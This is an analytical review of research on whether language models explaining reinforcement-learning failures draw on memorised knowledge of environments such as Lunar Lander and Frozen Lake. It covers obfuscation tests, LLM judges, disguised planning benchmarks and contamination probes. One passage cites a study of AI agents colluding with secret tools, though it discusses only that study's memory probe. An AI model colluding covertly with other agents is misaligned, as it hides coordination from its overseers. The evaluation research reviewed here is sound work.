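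The short Frozen Lake prompt contains a request for "a short and precise analysis" of why the agent failed, an explanation of the letters on the map, and the last two states with the action between them. It leaves out the fact that the ice is slippery. The short Lunar Lander prompt contains the same request, the names of the eight numbers in the state, the last 50 steps, and the total reward. The long prompts also include Gymnasium's documentation for the environment.

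The account of Frozen Lake is inconsistent. The text describes an 8×8 grid, but the printed prompt shows a 4×4 map. That map has four holes and 11 other tiles on which the agent could run out of time, so at most 15 failures could end on different tiles. To get 47 different final states, the agents must have played on larger or varying maps, or "final state" must cover more than the agent's position. This affects the question of memory because the printed map is Gymnasium's standard one, which a model may have memorized, whereas a randomly generated map would be new to it.

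### Six scores from GPT-5

GPT-5 was also the LLM judge. It scored each explanation between 0 and 1 on six metrics, using an evaluation library called DeepEval:

- **Prompt alignment:** does the explanation follow the instructions in the prompt?
- **Correctness:** is it factually and logically accurate about what the agent did, compared with an explanation provided by a human?
- **Helpfulness:** does it help a person understand the agent's behaviour?
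- **Conciseness:** does it communicate efficiently?
- **Relevance:** does it focus on the most important aspects of the trajectory and environment?
- **Coherence:** is it logically structured, readable and consistent?

A stock explanation could do well on most of these measures, since it is usually short, readable and on topic. Only correctness is scored against a human reference explanation, so any argument about memory depends mostly on that score.

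However, Suntharamoorthy and colleagues don't print any of the reference explanations or say whether each failure had its own. If all 44 crashes shared one general reference, such as "unstable descent with too much speed and tilt", a model that recited the usual causes would score well every time, and the correctness score would reward recall. The score would be much more informative if a person had studied each crash and written down its particular cause.

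One author read all 678 judged explanations and compared GPT-5's 4,068 scores, six per explanation, with their own assessment. The author found GPT-5 mostly reliable, except that it scored very short answers too high on conciseness. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues call this a plausibility check rather than a formal annotation study because it had only one rater, and they don't report how often the rater and GPT-5 agreed. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5 overrated fluent, half-true explanations, as Belouadah and colleagues' judges tended to.

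### What the obfuscation changed

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues disguised Lunar Lander by removing every reference to its name from the prompt and reversing the state representation. The models were explaining the same crashes as before, so the dynamics stayed the same.

"Reversed" most naturally means that the eight numbers appeared in the opposite order. The last state of the crash in the printed example would then be, after rounding:

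$$[\,0,\ 0,\ 1.638,\ 2.060,\ -0.255,\ -0.242,\ 0.007,\ 0.126\,]$$

The angle, 2.060, has moved from fifth place to fourth. The paper doesn't include the obfuscated prompt, so it is unclear whether the model still saw labels such as "angle" and "left_leg_contact", or actions such as "Fire main engine". The exact wording should be in the online code repository named in the paper.

If the labels and action names stayed in, hiding the name did little to disguise the environment. Something with an angle, two legs and a main engine that fails near zero height is fairly obviously a lander. The rewards would also help a model identify it, since they include −100 for a crash and, according to Gymnasium, 10 points for each leg on the ground.

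If the labels and action names were hidden along with the environment's name, the models had to explain each crash from 50 rows of unnamed numbers, which are a weak basis for an explanation.

The same drop in correctness could follow from a small change or a drastic one. The test also changed the name and the order of the numbers together, never just one of them. A model that usually reads the fifth number of a Lunar Lander state as the angle could go wrong because of the new order alone.

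### Short prompts scored higher

The same scoring problem affects both the obfuscated prompt and the comparison of short and long prompts, so it helps to look at the comparison first.

On average across models and environments, explanations from short prompts scored higher on all six metrics. The gap was widest for prompt alignment and conciseness, and small for the other four. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than Llama 3.2, especially on correctness. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1 on most metrics, but much lower on prompt alignment when the prompt was long. Average scores were similar for Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander.

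Suntharamoorthy and colleagues conclude that too much context makes explanations worse, but most of the effect may come from the length of the answers. The prompts ask for a short analysis, so a long answer can lose points on both conciseness and following instructions. The author who checked the scores found that the most common fault was an overlong explanation. Long prompts seem to have produced long answers, which may still identify the right cause.

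Correctness is more interesting here. Llama 3.2's median correctness was higher with the documentation in the prompt, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were more correct without it. The documentation contains much of what a model could have memorised about the environment, so a model that already knows it well should gain little from reading it again. By that logic, Llama 3.2 knew these environments least well, which would be plausible for the smallest of the three. It is then harder to believe that Llama 3.2's explanations of Lunar Lander rested heavily on memory, as the obfuscation result is supposed to suggest. (This is only weak evidence, because the medians combine both environments, and the paper elsewhere describes Llama's correctness as about equal under the two prompts.)

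In Frozen Lake, the documentation also includes the rule about slipping, which the short prompt leaves out. A model that has read it could point out that the agent may have chosen a sensible action and slid into the hole anyway. The judge's score for that explanation would depend on whether the human reference mentioned slipping. If the reference mentioned only that the agent walked into a hole, the better explanation could have scored lower.

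### Correctness without the name

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues compared the short Lunar Lander prompt with the obfuscated prompt, which hid the environment's name. Prompt alignment and conciseness rose substantially with the name hidden. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 scored about the same or higher on every metric except correctness, which fell for both. DeepSeek-R1 improved on all six metrics, including correctness.

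The authors describe overall quality as stable or slightly better, but an average over these six metrics can hide a drop in correctness. In a made-up example, if correctness fell by 0.12, prompt alignment and conciseness each rose by 0.06, and the other scores didn't move, the average would stay the same. But a developer looking for the cause of a crash would be worse off.

They interpret the correctness results as consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memorised knowledge of Lunar Lander, and with DeepSeek-R1 basing its explanations more directly on the trajectory. The results do fit that interpretation, but they also fit many others.

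It may even be noise. The text gives no figure for the size of any of these changes, and no confidence intervals or significance tests. It calls the differences between the original and obfuscated prompts "relatively modest". With 44 crashes, the 95% interval around an average change $\bar d$ is roughly

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{44}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes for individual crashes. If $s_d$ were 0.3, which is a guess, the interval would extend about 0.09 to either side, so an average drop of 0.05 would tell us very little. Some crashes may also resemble each other closely, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

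The split between the models isn't strong evidence of a real effect either. If hiding the name made no difference and each model's correctness was equally likely to rise or fall, the three models would still split two to one, as they did in the study, 75% of the time.

### Does a drop in correctness mean recall?

Suppose the changes are real. Correctness can move for several reasons when the name disappears, depending on what the name and any labels that went with it had been doing:

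| What the name or labels had been doing | Correctness without them |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the model used only the record | No change |
| Prompting recall of usual causes that fit these crashes | Falls |
| Prompting recall of usual causes that didn't fit them | Rises |
| Showing the model what the numbers meant | Falls |
| Helping the model to use the same words as the reference | Falls |
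| Encouraging longer answers with more mistakes | Rises |

Correctness falls in three rows, including recall. The other two need a closer look because either could lower correctness even if the model had based its explanation on the record.

**The names carry meaning.** A model may need them to apply what it knows to the record. If so, hiding them would make its explanations worse even if it had never recited a stock cause. The drop would then show that the model needs to know what it is looking at. That is much less worrying than recall, since a developer who asks about a real failure can normally supply the names.

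This explanation works only if the obfuscated prompt removed the labels, or if the model had been relying on the name to interpret them. If the prompt kept every label and removed only the words "Lunar Lander", recall becomes a more likely explanation, though the new order of the numbers could still have confused the model.

**The reference explanation may use a lander's vocabulary.** For example, a human might explain the printed crash as "the lander tipped over while firing its main engine". A model with an unlabelled record might write that the fourth value grew from 0.51 to 2.06 while the agent repeated the same action. Both describe the same failure, but a judge comparing them may not notice, and may give the model's explanation a low score for correctness.

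The judge may have lost information as well. GPT-5 presumably knows about as much about Lunar Lander when judging as when explaining, and it can use that knowledge to check an explanation that mentions engines and legs. It may find an explanation in neutral terms much harder to check. To rule this out, the experimenters could also write the references in neutral terms, or translate every explanation back into Lunar Lander terms before scoring it.

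GPT-5 judged its own explanations, but any resulting bias matters less for the drops in score than for the ranking of the models, where GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was slight. If GPT-5 gave its own text a fixed bonus, its scores would rise under both prompts and the difference between them would not change. The bonus could explain GPT-5's drop only if it shrank when the name was hidden, and it couldn't explain Llama 3.2's drop at all.

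Shorter answers may also have affected the correctness scores. GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave more concise explanations when the name was hidden. If a reference listed several causes, an explanation that gave only one could lose points for correctness even if it contained no errors. But a shorter explanation also has less room for mistakes, so it isn't clear whether brevity would raise or lower the scores.

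The causes that the models named don't show whether the models relied on the record or on memory. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues report that the models generally identified problems such as instability, velocity and orientation in Lunar Lander. These are the stock causes, but they were probably also real problems in many of the crashes. The paper doesn't report how many of the 44 crashes had each cause, so we can't calculate what a stock answer would have scored.

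### What DeepSeek-R1's gain can show

DeepSeek-R1's improvement is the most surprising result, and it doesn't fit the authors' explanation very well. If DeepSeek-R1 had based its explanations entirely on the record, hiding the name should have made no difference, but its correctness rose. If the change is real, something about the original prompt had been making its explanations worse.

Misleading memory could explain this result. With "Lunar Lander" in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 may have given the usual causes of failure even when they didn't fit the crash, and without the name it may have relied on the numbers instead. That would make DeepSeek-R1 the clearest case of interference from prior knowledge in the study. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that removing context let the model focus on the important information. It would also mean that DeepSeek-R1's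 explanations were less grounded in the record than they should have been when the prompt included the name, which is the condition closest to ordinary use.

Another possibility is that DeepSeek-R1 recognised the environment anyway. If the labels were removed, this would be quite a natural explanation, because the model would have little besides the numbers to go on and could hardly match a reference about tilt and engines without working out that they describe a lander. The higher score would then depend on more prior knowledge rather than less. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so searching that text for guesses about the environment would be an easy check, although the model could recognise the environment without mentioning it.

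The gain is evidence against the view that a model needs the environment's name to explain the failure, since DeepSeek-R1 apparently managed without it. We can't tell from the correctness score how it did so.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues note that the modest differences may mean their changes didn't fully suppress prior knowledge, and they call for more radical transformations of the environment. The differences could equally be modest because the models weren't using much memory in the first place. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether each model still recognised Lunar Lander.

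### Newer models on the same lake

All three models were at least a year old when the proceedings came out in September 2026, and no one appears to have published a repetition of the experiment with newer ones. In the closest follow-up, two of the same authors, Gross and Spieker, tested Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B on seven environments, including slippery Frozen Lake on a 4×4 map.

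The models answered questions whose exact answers a program can calculate from the environment's rules, such as which action is best in a given state or how likely the agent is to reach the goal. No names were hidden, and the models weren't asked to explain failures. But an explanation of a failure often depends on the answers to such questions. To claim that the agent should have gone down, for example, a model has to know that down was better.

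Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85 over all seven environments, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B 0.43, compared with 0.51 for random answers. Qwen3.5 was nearly perfect on two classic puzzles, scoring 0.99 on the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and 0.98 on measuring water with jugs. It averaged 0.82 on Frozen Lake, but named a best action in only 55% of the states in the main test. Gemma 4 31B also scored 55%, and random answers scored 27%.

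Frozen Lake is also famous, so the models' difficulty there suggests that familiarity alone isn't enough to do well. A model may know the rules and the map and still fail to work out which action is safest on slippery ice. The models could have scored high on the puzzles because they memorized solutions, which are widely available online, or because nothing in the puzzles happens by chance. Running the same tests with the names and stories disguised would help separate these explanations.

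The Frozen Lake results also show roughly how much a model's answers can vary between runs. Gross and Spieker ran each type of question on up to 20 states, chosen for their difficulty in one run and at random in the other. But the 4×4 map has only 11 tiles where the agent has a choice, so both runs probably covered all of them. Qwen3.5 scored 0.55 in one run and 0.73 in the other, which would be 6 and 8 correct answers out of 11, even though the researchers had set the models to answer as consistently as possible. Gemma 4 31B had the same score both times. If Qwen3.5 did change two of its 11 answers between runs, a modest shift in correctness between two prompts is hard to interpret when each model explained each crash only once.

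## How much can renaming an environment show?

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspected that their disguise was too weak, since it only removed Lunar Lander's name and reversed the order of the state variables. Stronger disguises are easy to build, and researchers in automated planning have used them since 1998. But a stronger disguise also makes the record harder to understand, so a model may do worse either because it can no longer recall the environment or because the task has become more difficult.

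### The same crash under new names

Suppose a researcher gives every state a new name with a one-to-one function $f$, and every action a new name with a one-to-one function $g$. No two states share a new name, so anyone with the key can translate back. The renamed environment has the same dynamics as the original if, for every state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$,

$$T'(f(s), g(a)) = f(T(s, a)), \qquad R'(f(s), g(a), f(s')) = R(s, a, s').$$

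Acting and then renaming gives the same result as renaming and then acting, and the rewards don't change. If transitions are random, the first condition becomes $P'(f(s), g(a), f(s')) = P(s, a, s')$.

Renaming also leaves the cause of a failure unchanged. For example, if firing the left engine at step 480 would have prevented a crash, the renamed action at step 480 would have prevented it in the renamed environment, because each later state is the renamed version of the original state.

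Now let $\varphi$ translate a whole record $\tau$, or a cause stated in its terms, into the new names. An explainer $E$ that works only from the data should satisfy

$$\varphi^{-1}\big(E(\varphi(\tau))\big) = E(\tau).$$

If a model explains a crash from the record, it should name the same cause when the environment is renamed, once its answer is translated back. If its answers to the two versions differ by more than its answers to repeated runs of one prompt, the model must be using the names for something.

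A model can pass this test without using the record. One that answers "the agent lost control" for every crash passes perfectly, and one that recognises the environment despite the renaming may too.

The test is also unfair if the new names destroy the patterns needed to explain a failure. If a researcher replaced each of the 50 logged states with a different random word, the dynamics would stay the same, but nobody could find a growing tilt in the log. Explaining a single crash depends on seeing that 0.51 is close to 0.55 and far from 2.06, so a useful renaming has to preserve such relationships.

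### Why a lower score doesn't prove recall

Disguising an environment can lower a model's score by hiding what the numbers mean. Even a disguise that removes no information can make the same inference harder.

Gross and Spieker came across this problem in an earlier paper, *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning* (2024), in which a language model proposed safer actions for a cleaning agent and explained its failures. They kept the environment private so that it couldn't have been in the model's training text. Memory of the environment therefore can't explain why the model did much worse when they described it as a Markov decision process in PRISM, a formal modelling language, than when they described it in ordinary English.

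A famous environment can also come in an unfamiliar format. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) lists Frozen Lake, Sokoban and Sudoku among environments whose states are unfamiliar to a language model and hard for it to parse.

### Five disguises for one crash

The change in score from a single disguise is hard to interpret, but a series of increasingly strong disguises gives a pattern of changes. The table below applies such a series to the final state of the crash that Suntharamoorthy and colleagues print. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

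| Disguise | State and action at step 501 |
|---|---|
| Drop the title | x 0.126, y 0.007, x velocity −0.242, y velocity −0.255, angle 2.060, angular velocity 1.638, left leg 0, right leg 0; fire main engine |
| Rename the variables and actions | 0.126, 0.007, −0.242, −0.255, 2.060, 1.638, 0, 0; action C |
| Reorder the values | −0.255, 2.060, 0, 0.126, 0, −0.242, 1.638, 0.007; action C |
| Flip signs and rescale | −1.019, −1.030, 0, 1.012, 0, 2.415, −4.914, 0.296; action C |
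| Mix the values | −0.209, −0.220, 0.810, 1.822, 0.810, 3.225, −4.104, 1.106; action C |

Removing the environment's name hides very little if the observed values keep their labels. Even without labels, a model that has memorized Gymnasium's documentation can identify the fifth value as the angle from its place in the order. Reordering the values prevents this.

The fourth disguise multiplies the reordered values by 4, −0.5, 5, 8, 2, −10, −3 and 40, so they no longer fall in their usual ranges. The vertical position, for example, no longer looks like a height close to zero. A steady rise in the original is still a steady rise, or a steady fall if the multiplier is negative.

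The last disguise multiplies the state by an invertible matrix, so that every new value depends on all eight old ones. The matrix here is $M = I - \tfrac{1}{4}J$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is an 8×8 matrix of ones. It subtracts a quarter of the total from each value, and applying it a second time restores the originals. No column now stands for a physical quantity. If $z_1, \dots, z_8$ are the values in the last row, the craft's angle is

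$$\theta = -2\left(z_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{8} z_i\right) = 2.060.$$

All the information about the tilt is still there, but a model would have to discover something like this formula before it could identify the tilt as the cause, and it probably couldn't do that from one crash. A low score at this level would therefore be weak evidence of recall. Asking the model for a step and an action, such as "action C at step 480", would make scoring easier because only the action would have to be translated, using the key.

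### What still gives Lunar Lander away

Even a heavily disguised log contains clues to the environment:

- Each state has eight values.
- Two of the values are only ever 0 or 1. Rescaling changes the 1 but leaves two columns that each take only two values.
- The agent has four actions.
- The final reward is −100, after much smaller rewards.
- Three columns track how fast three others change, because the state contains both positions and velocities.

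Some of these clues are easy to remove. A researcher can combine the two leg flags into a single code from 0 to 3, which leaves seven values without losing information. She can also add a column calculated from the others. Multiplying every reward by 0.37 would turn −100 into −37, which changes the reward function but not which policy is best. The sudden large penalty at the end would remain, and the number of actions is hard to hide if the prompt has to list them.

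In this example, mixing only partly hides the flags. Both flag columns contain 0.810 at step 501, and they would match whenever neither leg touches the ground. A less regular matrix would prevent these matches.

Renaming can also fail to disguise an environment when clues to the original are carelessly left in the prompt. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests models on a scrambled version of Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. The scrambled files replace "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3", but the printed prompt still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain" and names the domain "mystery-blocks".

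### Mystery Blocksworld

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. The prompt gives the model all the rules, so in principle the names of the actions don't matter.

Drew McDermott introduced a disguised "Mystery" domain at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on any particular domain. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models. In one version of their Mystery Blocksworld, "pickup" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "handempty" became "harmony". They called these names deceptive, because the words' usual meanings don't fit what they stand for. Another version used random names,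 which have no meaning.

GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems with the ordinary names, but only 1 with the deceptive names and none with the random ones. When the prompts used a formal planning language instead of English, it solved 106 ordinary problems and 3 deceptive ones. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from largely the same group, reports slightly higher scores for GPT-4 on the disguised problems, 26 and 12 out of 600. It concludes that GPT-4 probably solved the ordinary problems by pattern matching, because real reasoning should have worked on the renamed problems too.

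That conclusion is too strong if "should have survived" means that the score shouldn't drop at all. The equation above describes an ideal explainer that never loses track of the new names. A model that can reason, but makes more mistakes when it has to keep track of "feast" and "harmony" over a dozen steps, would also lose points. Still, a drop from 210 to 0 or 1 suggests that the model did little reasoning that didn't depend on names.

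The wrong answers can be more informative than the score. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained as a planner scored 0% on disguised Blocksworld, which it hadn't seen in training. It tended to ignore the new vocabulary and write actions from the original Blocksworld, which didn't exist in the disguised version. Difficulty alone would be more likely to produce muddled plans in the new vocabulary. The paper's optimistic reading is that the model had connected the disguised problem with the original, but even then it relied on the rules it remembered.

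*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) proposes a useful control in which the model is given the key for translating Mystery Blocksworld back into ordinary Blocksworld. A model that can combine reasoning steps should then recover most of its lost performance. In a test of failure explanations, the key would restore the meaning of the names and anything the model remembers about them, but the record would still use the unfamiliar symbols. If the score stayed low even with the key, the symbols would more likely be the problem.

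### Reading the rules and using them

A model may do badly on a disguised problem because it can't understand the rules, or because it understands them but can't plan with them. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested models in two ways that help separate these causes. In direct planning, the model wrote the plan itself. In translation, it turned the description into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a conventional solver then searched for the plan. The solver treats names as arbitrary symbols, so they can't affect the search.

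The table shows how many of 100 problems each model got right:

| Model | Direct, ordinary | Direct, disguised | Translation, ordinary | Translation, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 88 | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 24 | 69 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 33 | 65 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 | 1 | 69 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 11 | 39 | 63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 10 | 16 | 85 |
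| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 89 |

Every model got better at translation but worse at direct planning, where the performance of most models collapsed. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode translated all 100 disguised problems well enough for the solver to find a valid plan, yet it solved only 33 of them directly. So it could interpret the renamed rules but often failed when it had to plan with them.

Huang and colleagues interpret the drop in direct planning performance as a sign of some memorisation. They may be right, but performance would also drop if nonsense words made it harder to plan many steps ahead. The translation scores rule out a failure to understand the rules, but not this difficulty with planning.

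The rise in the translation scores is odd, because nonsense words shouldn't make a description easier to translate. Memory may have interfered with the ordinary problems. When the prompt contains the word "stack", a model may write the Blocksworld rules from memory, with slight differences from the ones in the prompt, but when the words are nonsense it has to copy what is there. The two sets may also have been worded differently. Huang and Zhang's *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), which supplied the ordinary problems, describes them at three levels of naturalness, and only the most rigid level follows the template of Mystery Blocksworld. If the disguised set used that template and the ordinary set didn't, the disguised rules would have been easier to turn into code. However, Huang and colleagues describe the disguised set as the same problems with the names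 replaced, which makes a difference in wording less likely.

Translation stopped being robust once the problems included one extra sentence, such as a rule against putting a certain block on top of another. Gemini-3-Flash got 60 ordinary problems right and 31 disguised ones, while DeepSeek-R1 got 40 and 20. The models had to work out how the extra rule changed the others, instead of converting the description line by line. Explaining a crash is more like working out how rules interact than like converting them line by line.

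### Frontier models on disguised competition problems

The collapse on Mystery Blocksworld is partly specific to older models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some problems had as many as 477 blocks. The models could have seen the domains in training, but not solutions to these problems. In the disguised versions, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. Each model had one attempt per problem, without tools, and a program checked every plan.

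| Model | Solved with original names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

The strongest conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 problems with either set of names, as the equation requires of a program that works only from the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to meeting this requirement, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were further from it.

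DeepSeek-R1 lost a larger share of its solutions here than any model except GPT-4.1, and on Huang and colleagues' problems it fell from 91 to 24. In the lander study, its explanations became more correct when the name was hidden, but given these losses, that gain is more likely to reflect the mild disguise, or chance, than a general independence from names.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it writes while working towards an answer) on the disguised problems, although its score barely changed. The extra tokens suggest that the disguise made the problems harder, though the model could still solve most of them. It sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may only reflect that limit. A study that reports only scores would not show the increase in reasoning.

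Corrêa and colleagues also read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it recognised some of the domains from their structure alone. It identified Sokoban, for example, from a grid with boxes to push, although every name was a random string. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the other four:

| Domain | Recognised? | Original names (of 45) | Random names |
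|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the others, drops of 7% and 5%. If it had depended heavily on remembering the domains, its score should have dropped less in the ones it recognised. This is good evidence that its planning isn't just recall, as Corrêa and colleagues argue. The results for single domains are too noisy to support much more. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with the original ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner problems with random names, up from 31.

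The recognised domains also show that a model can still recognise an environment when every name is hidden. Lunar Lander, with its eight values and two flags, could well be as recognisable as Sokoban.

### When the names carry information

The PDDL files for the competition problems state what each action requires and changes, so a model can work out what "act3" does without knowing its original name. A Lunar Lander log contains no such rules to make up for missing labels.

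An experiment in *EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the lander case in this respect. It used GPT-4-Turbo to design training environments for a small reinforcement learning agent that played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making an iron pickaxe. The model chose settings like how rare coal was and how much wood the agent started with, then revised them based on which achievements the agent struggled with.

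Zala and colleagues then replaced the names of these settings. "Coal_rarity" became "parameter2", its options became "optionE" to "optionG", and "wood_pickaxe" became "item7". The agent's score, an average of its success rates on the achievements, fell from 32.2 to 28.5. An agent that trained for the same number of steps without model-designed environments scored 26.4. So with the new names, the agent lost nearly two thirds of the benefit it had gained from the model's environments.

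Zala and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model's prior knowledge helps it design environments, but the result doesn't show that the model remembered Crafter. Someone who had never heard of the game could guess what "coal_rarity" does, but nobody could guess it from the name "parameter2". The score also measures how well an agent learned to play, so it is only indirect evidence about the model and no evidence about explanations.

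A fairer renaming test for Lunar Lander would therefore state the rules in the prompt using the new names, with an equation for how each value changes after each action. The original names would then be redundant, as they are in PDDL. The prompt would be long, and a model might recognise the equations, but missing information could no longer cause a drop in the score.

### Telling recall from difficulty

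To interpret the ladder, a researcher needs to know the point at which the model stops recognising Lunar Lander, which takes a separate recognition probe. The two explanations then predict different patterns:

| | Recall of usual causes | Greater difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the score falls | Mostly where recognition ends | A little with each disguise, including those after recognition has ended |
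| Which crashes suffer most | Those with a typical cause | Those with long or complicated records |
| Typical wrong answers | Usual lander problems that the record doesn't support | Misread values and confused columns |
| More reasoning, or a stronger model | Makes little difference | Reduces the fall |
| An unpublished environment | Little or no fall | A similar fall |

A sharp drop in accuracy when a model stops recognizing the environment doesn't establish that it was recalling stock causes, because a model that was applying its knowledge of landers to the record would also lose the use of that knowledge. Crashes with unusual causes can help distinguish these explanations. If the model was recalling the usual causes, it was already getting these crashes wrong, so hiding the environment can't make its answers much worse and may improve them. If it was applying its knowledge to the record,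 its explanations of unusual crashes should get worse, as should its explanations of other crashes.

The comparison with an unpublished environment can also give a rough number. Let $L_0$ be the average correctness of a model's explanations of Lunar Lander crashes in the original format, and $L_k$ the average under disguise $k$. Let $N_0$ and $N_k$ be the same averages for a new environment that no model can have seen, with a similar number of values and actions and equally clear labels. The part of the fall that comes from familiarity with Lunar Lander is then roughly

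$$(L_0 - L_k) - (N_0 - N_k).$$

Suppose renaming lowers correctness by 0.30 for Lunar Lander and by 0.25 for the new environment. Then only about 0.05 of the Lunar Lander drop comes from familiarity, and most of the drop would have happened with any environment. This estimate depends on how closely the two environments match, and it doesn't separate stock causes from properly applied knowledge. Still, without the second environment, the whole 0.30 could be mistaken for the effect of recall.

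## How can one find out what a model already knows about an environment?

A researcher can find out what a model knows about an environment by questioning it, searching its training text, or examining what it computes while it reads and writes. No published study appears to apply any of these methods to explanations of reinforcement learning failures, so the evidence comes from studies of games, tables, computer code and planning problems.

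### Asking the model directly

The simplest method is to ask the model, as Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They studied language models in two games: Liar's Bar, a card game about bluffing, and Cleanup, in which players collect apples and have to keep a river clean so that more apples grow. To check whether the models' behaviour might come from memory, they asked twelve models to describe both games in detail. The prompts asked, for example, which cards are in the deck and how long a player stays frozen after a "zap", and told the models not to make up rules.

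Eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families replied that they knew neither game. The other four gave mixed answers:

| Model | Liar's Bar | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Described a different game, with 30 cards showing drinks | Confused zapping players with cleaning the river |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Didn't know it | A zap lasts 25 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Didn't know it | A zap lasts 25 steps ("about 90% sure") |
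| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unsure of the rules | Unsure, often 25 to 50 steps |

Zeng and Rudzicz adapted both games, and in their version of Cleanup a zap lasts 5 steps. They correctly conclude that no model described their set-up, but memory could still have influenced the models. All four models in the table described the standard Cleanup, and a model that knows the standard game may apply that knowledge to a modified one.

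A model's report of what it knows is also unreliable. The warning against making up rules may have led some models to deny knowledge they had. Cleanup dates from 2018, so it would be a little surprising if it were missing from the training data of all eight models. GPT-4.1 made the opposite mistake with Liar's Bar, claiming knowledge it lacked. The Cleanup prompt also mentioned the research field, the suite the environment belongs to and the zap, so a model could have pieced together a plausible description from the question.

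The wrong answers are still useful, because a researcher can collect them before showing a model any records and then look for them in its explanations. For example, two models both answered 25 steps, presumably because they had read the same sources. If one of them later explained a failure by a 25-step freeze, when the freeze described in the prompt lasted 5 steps, the figure would almost certainly have come from memory.

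### Questions that guessing can't answer

A better probe asks for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out. Anyone could guess that a crash costs the lander points, but hardly anyone could guess that Gymnasium's conversion factor for vertical velocity is 7.5. The standard 4×4 map of Frozen Lake works well too. It has four holes on the 14 tiles between start and goal, and there are

$$\binom{14}{4} = 1001$$

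ways to place them. A model that draws the right map without having seen it in the prompt has very probably memorised it.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, built four tests on this principle for public datasets stored as tables:

- **Header test:** the model sees the first rows of the file and has to continue them word for word.
- **Row completion:** it sees several consecutive rows from somewhere in the file and has to write the next one.
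- **Feature completion:** it sees one row with a highly unusual value missing, such as a name, and has to fill it in.
- **First token:** it only has to produce the beginning of the next row.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed the header test on all six popular datasets and on none of the five newer or less accessible ones. For four of the six, they could also reproduce rows or values from elsewhere in the file. One of the other five, a credit-scoring dataset, shows why knowledge and memorisation need separate tests. Both models could give its column names and typical values, but neither showed any sign of having memorised its rows.

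Bordt and colleagues point out that passing such a test is strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that has memorised a text may still fail if the prompt doesn't bring it out, so failure is only weak evidence against memorisation. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on six open models in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*. None of the models reproduced a single row of Adult, a dataset on incomes, in 250 attempts. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, one model reproduced a row in 182 of 250 attempts.

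Silvestri and colleagues therefore made the questions easier. The model chooses the missing values from five options, or picks the one real row from among five. They repeat the questions on altered versions of the table, including one with anonymous labels and one that shuffles the values within each column, so that every value is realistic but the rows are not. They found prior exposure to four of eight datasets. However, a model counts as "contaminated" if it does significantly better than random guessing on the real table, which a model that knows how education relates to income might manage without having seen the data. The researchers treat such a score as the weakest level of evidence, and also compare the models with guesses based on how often each value occurs.

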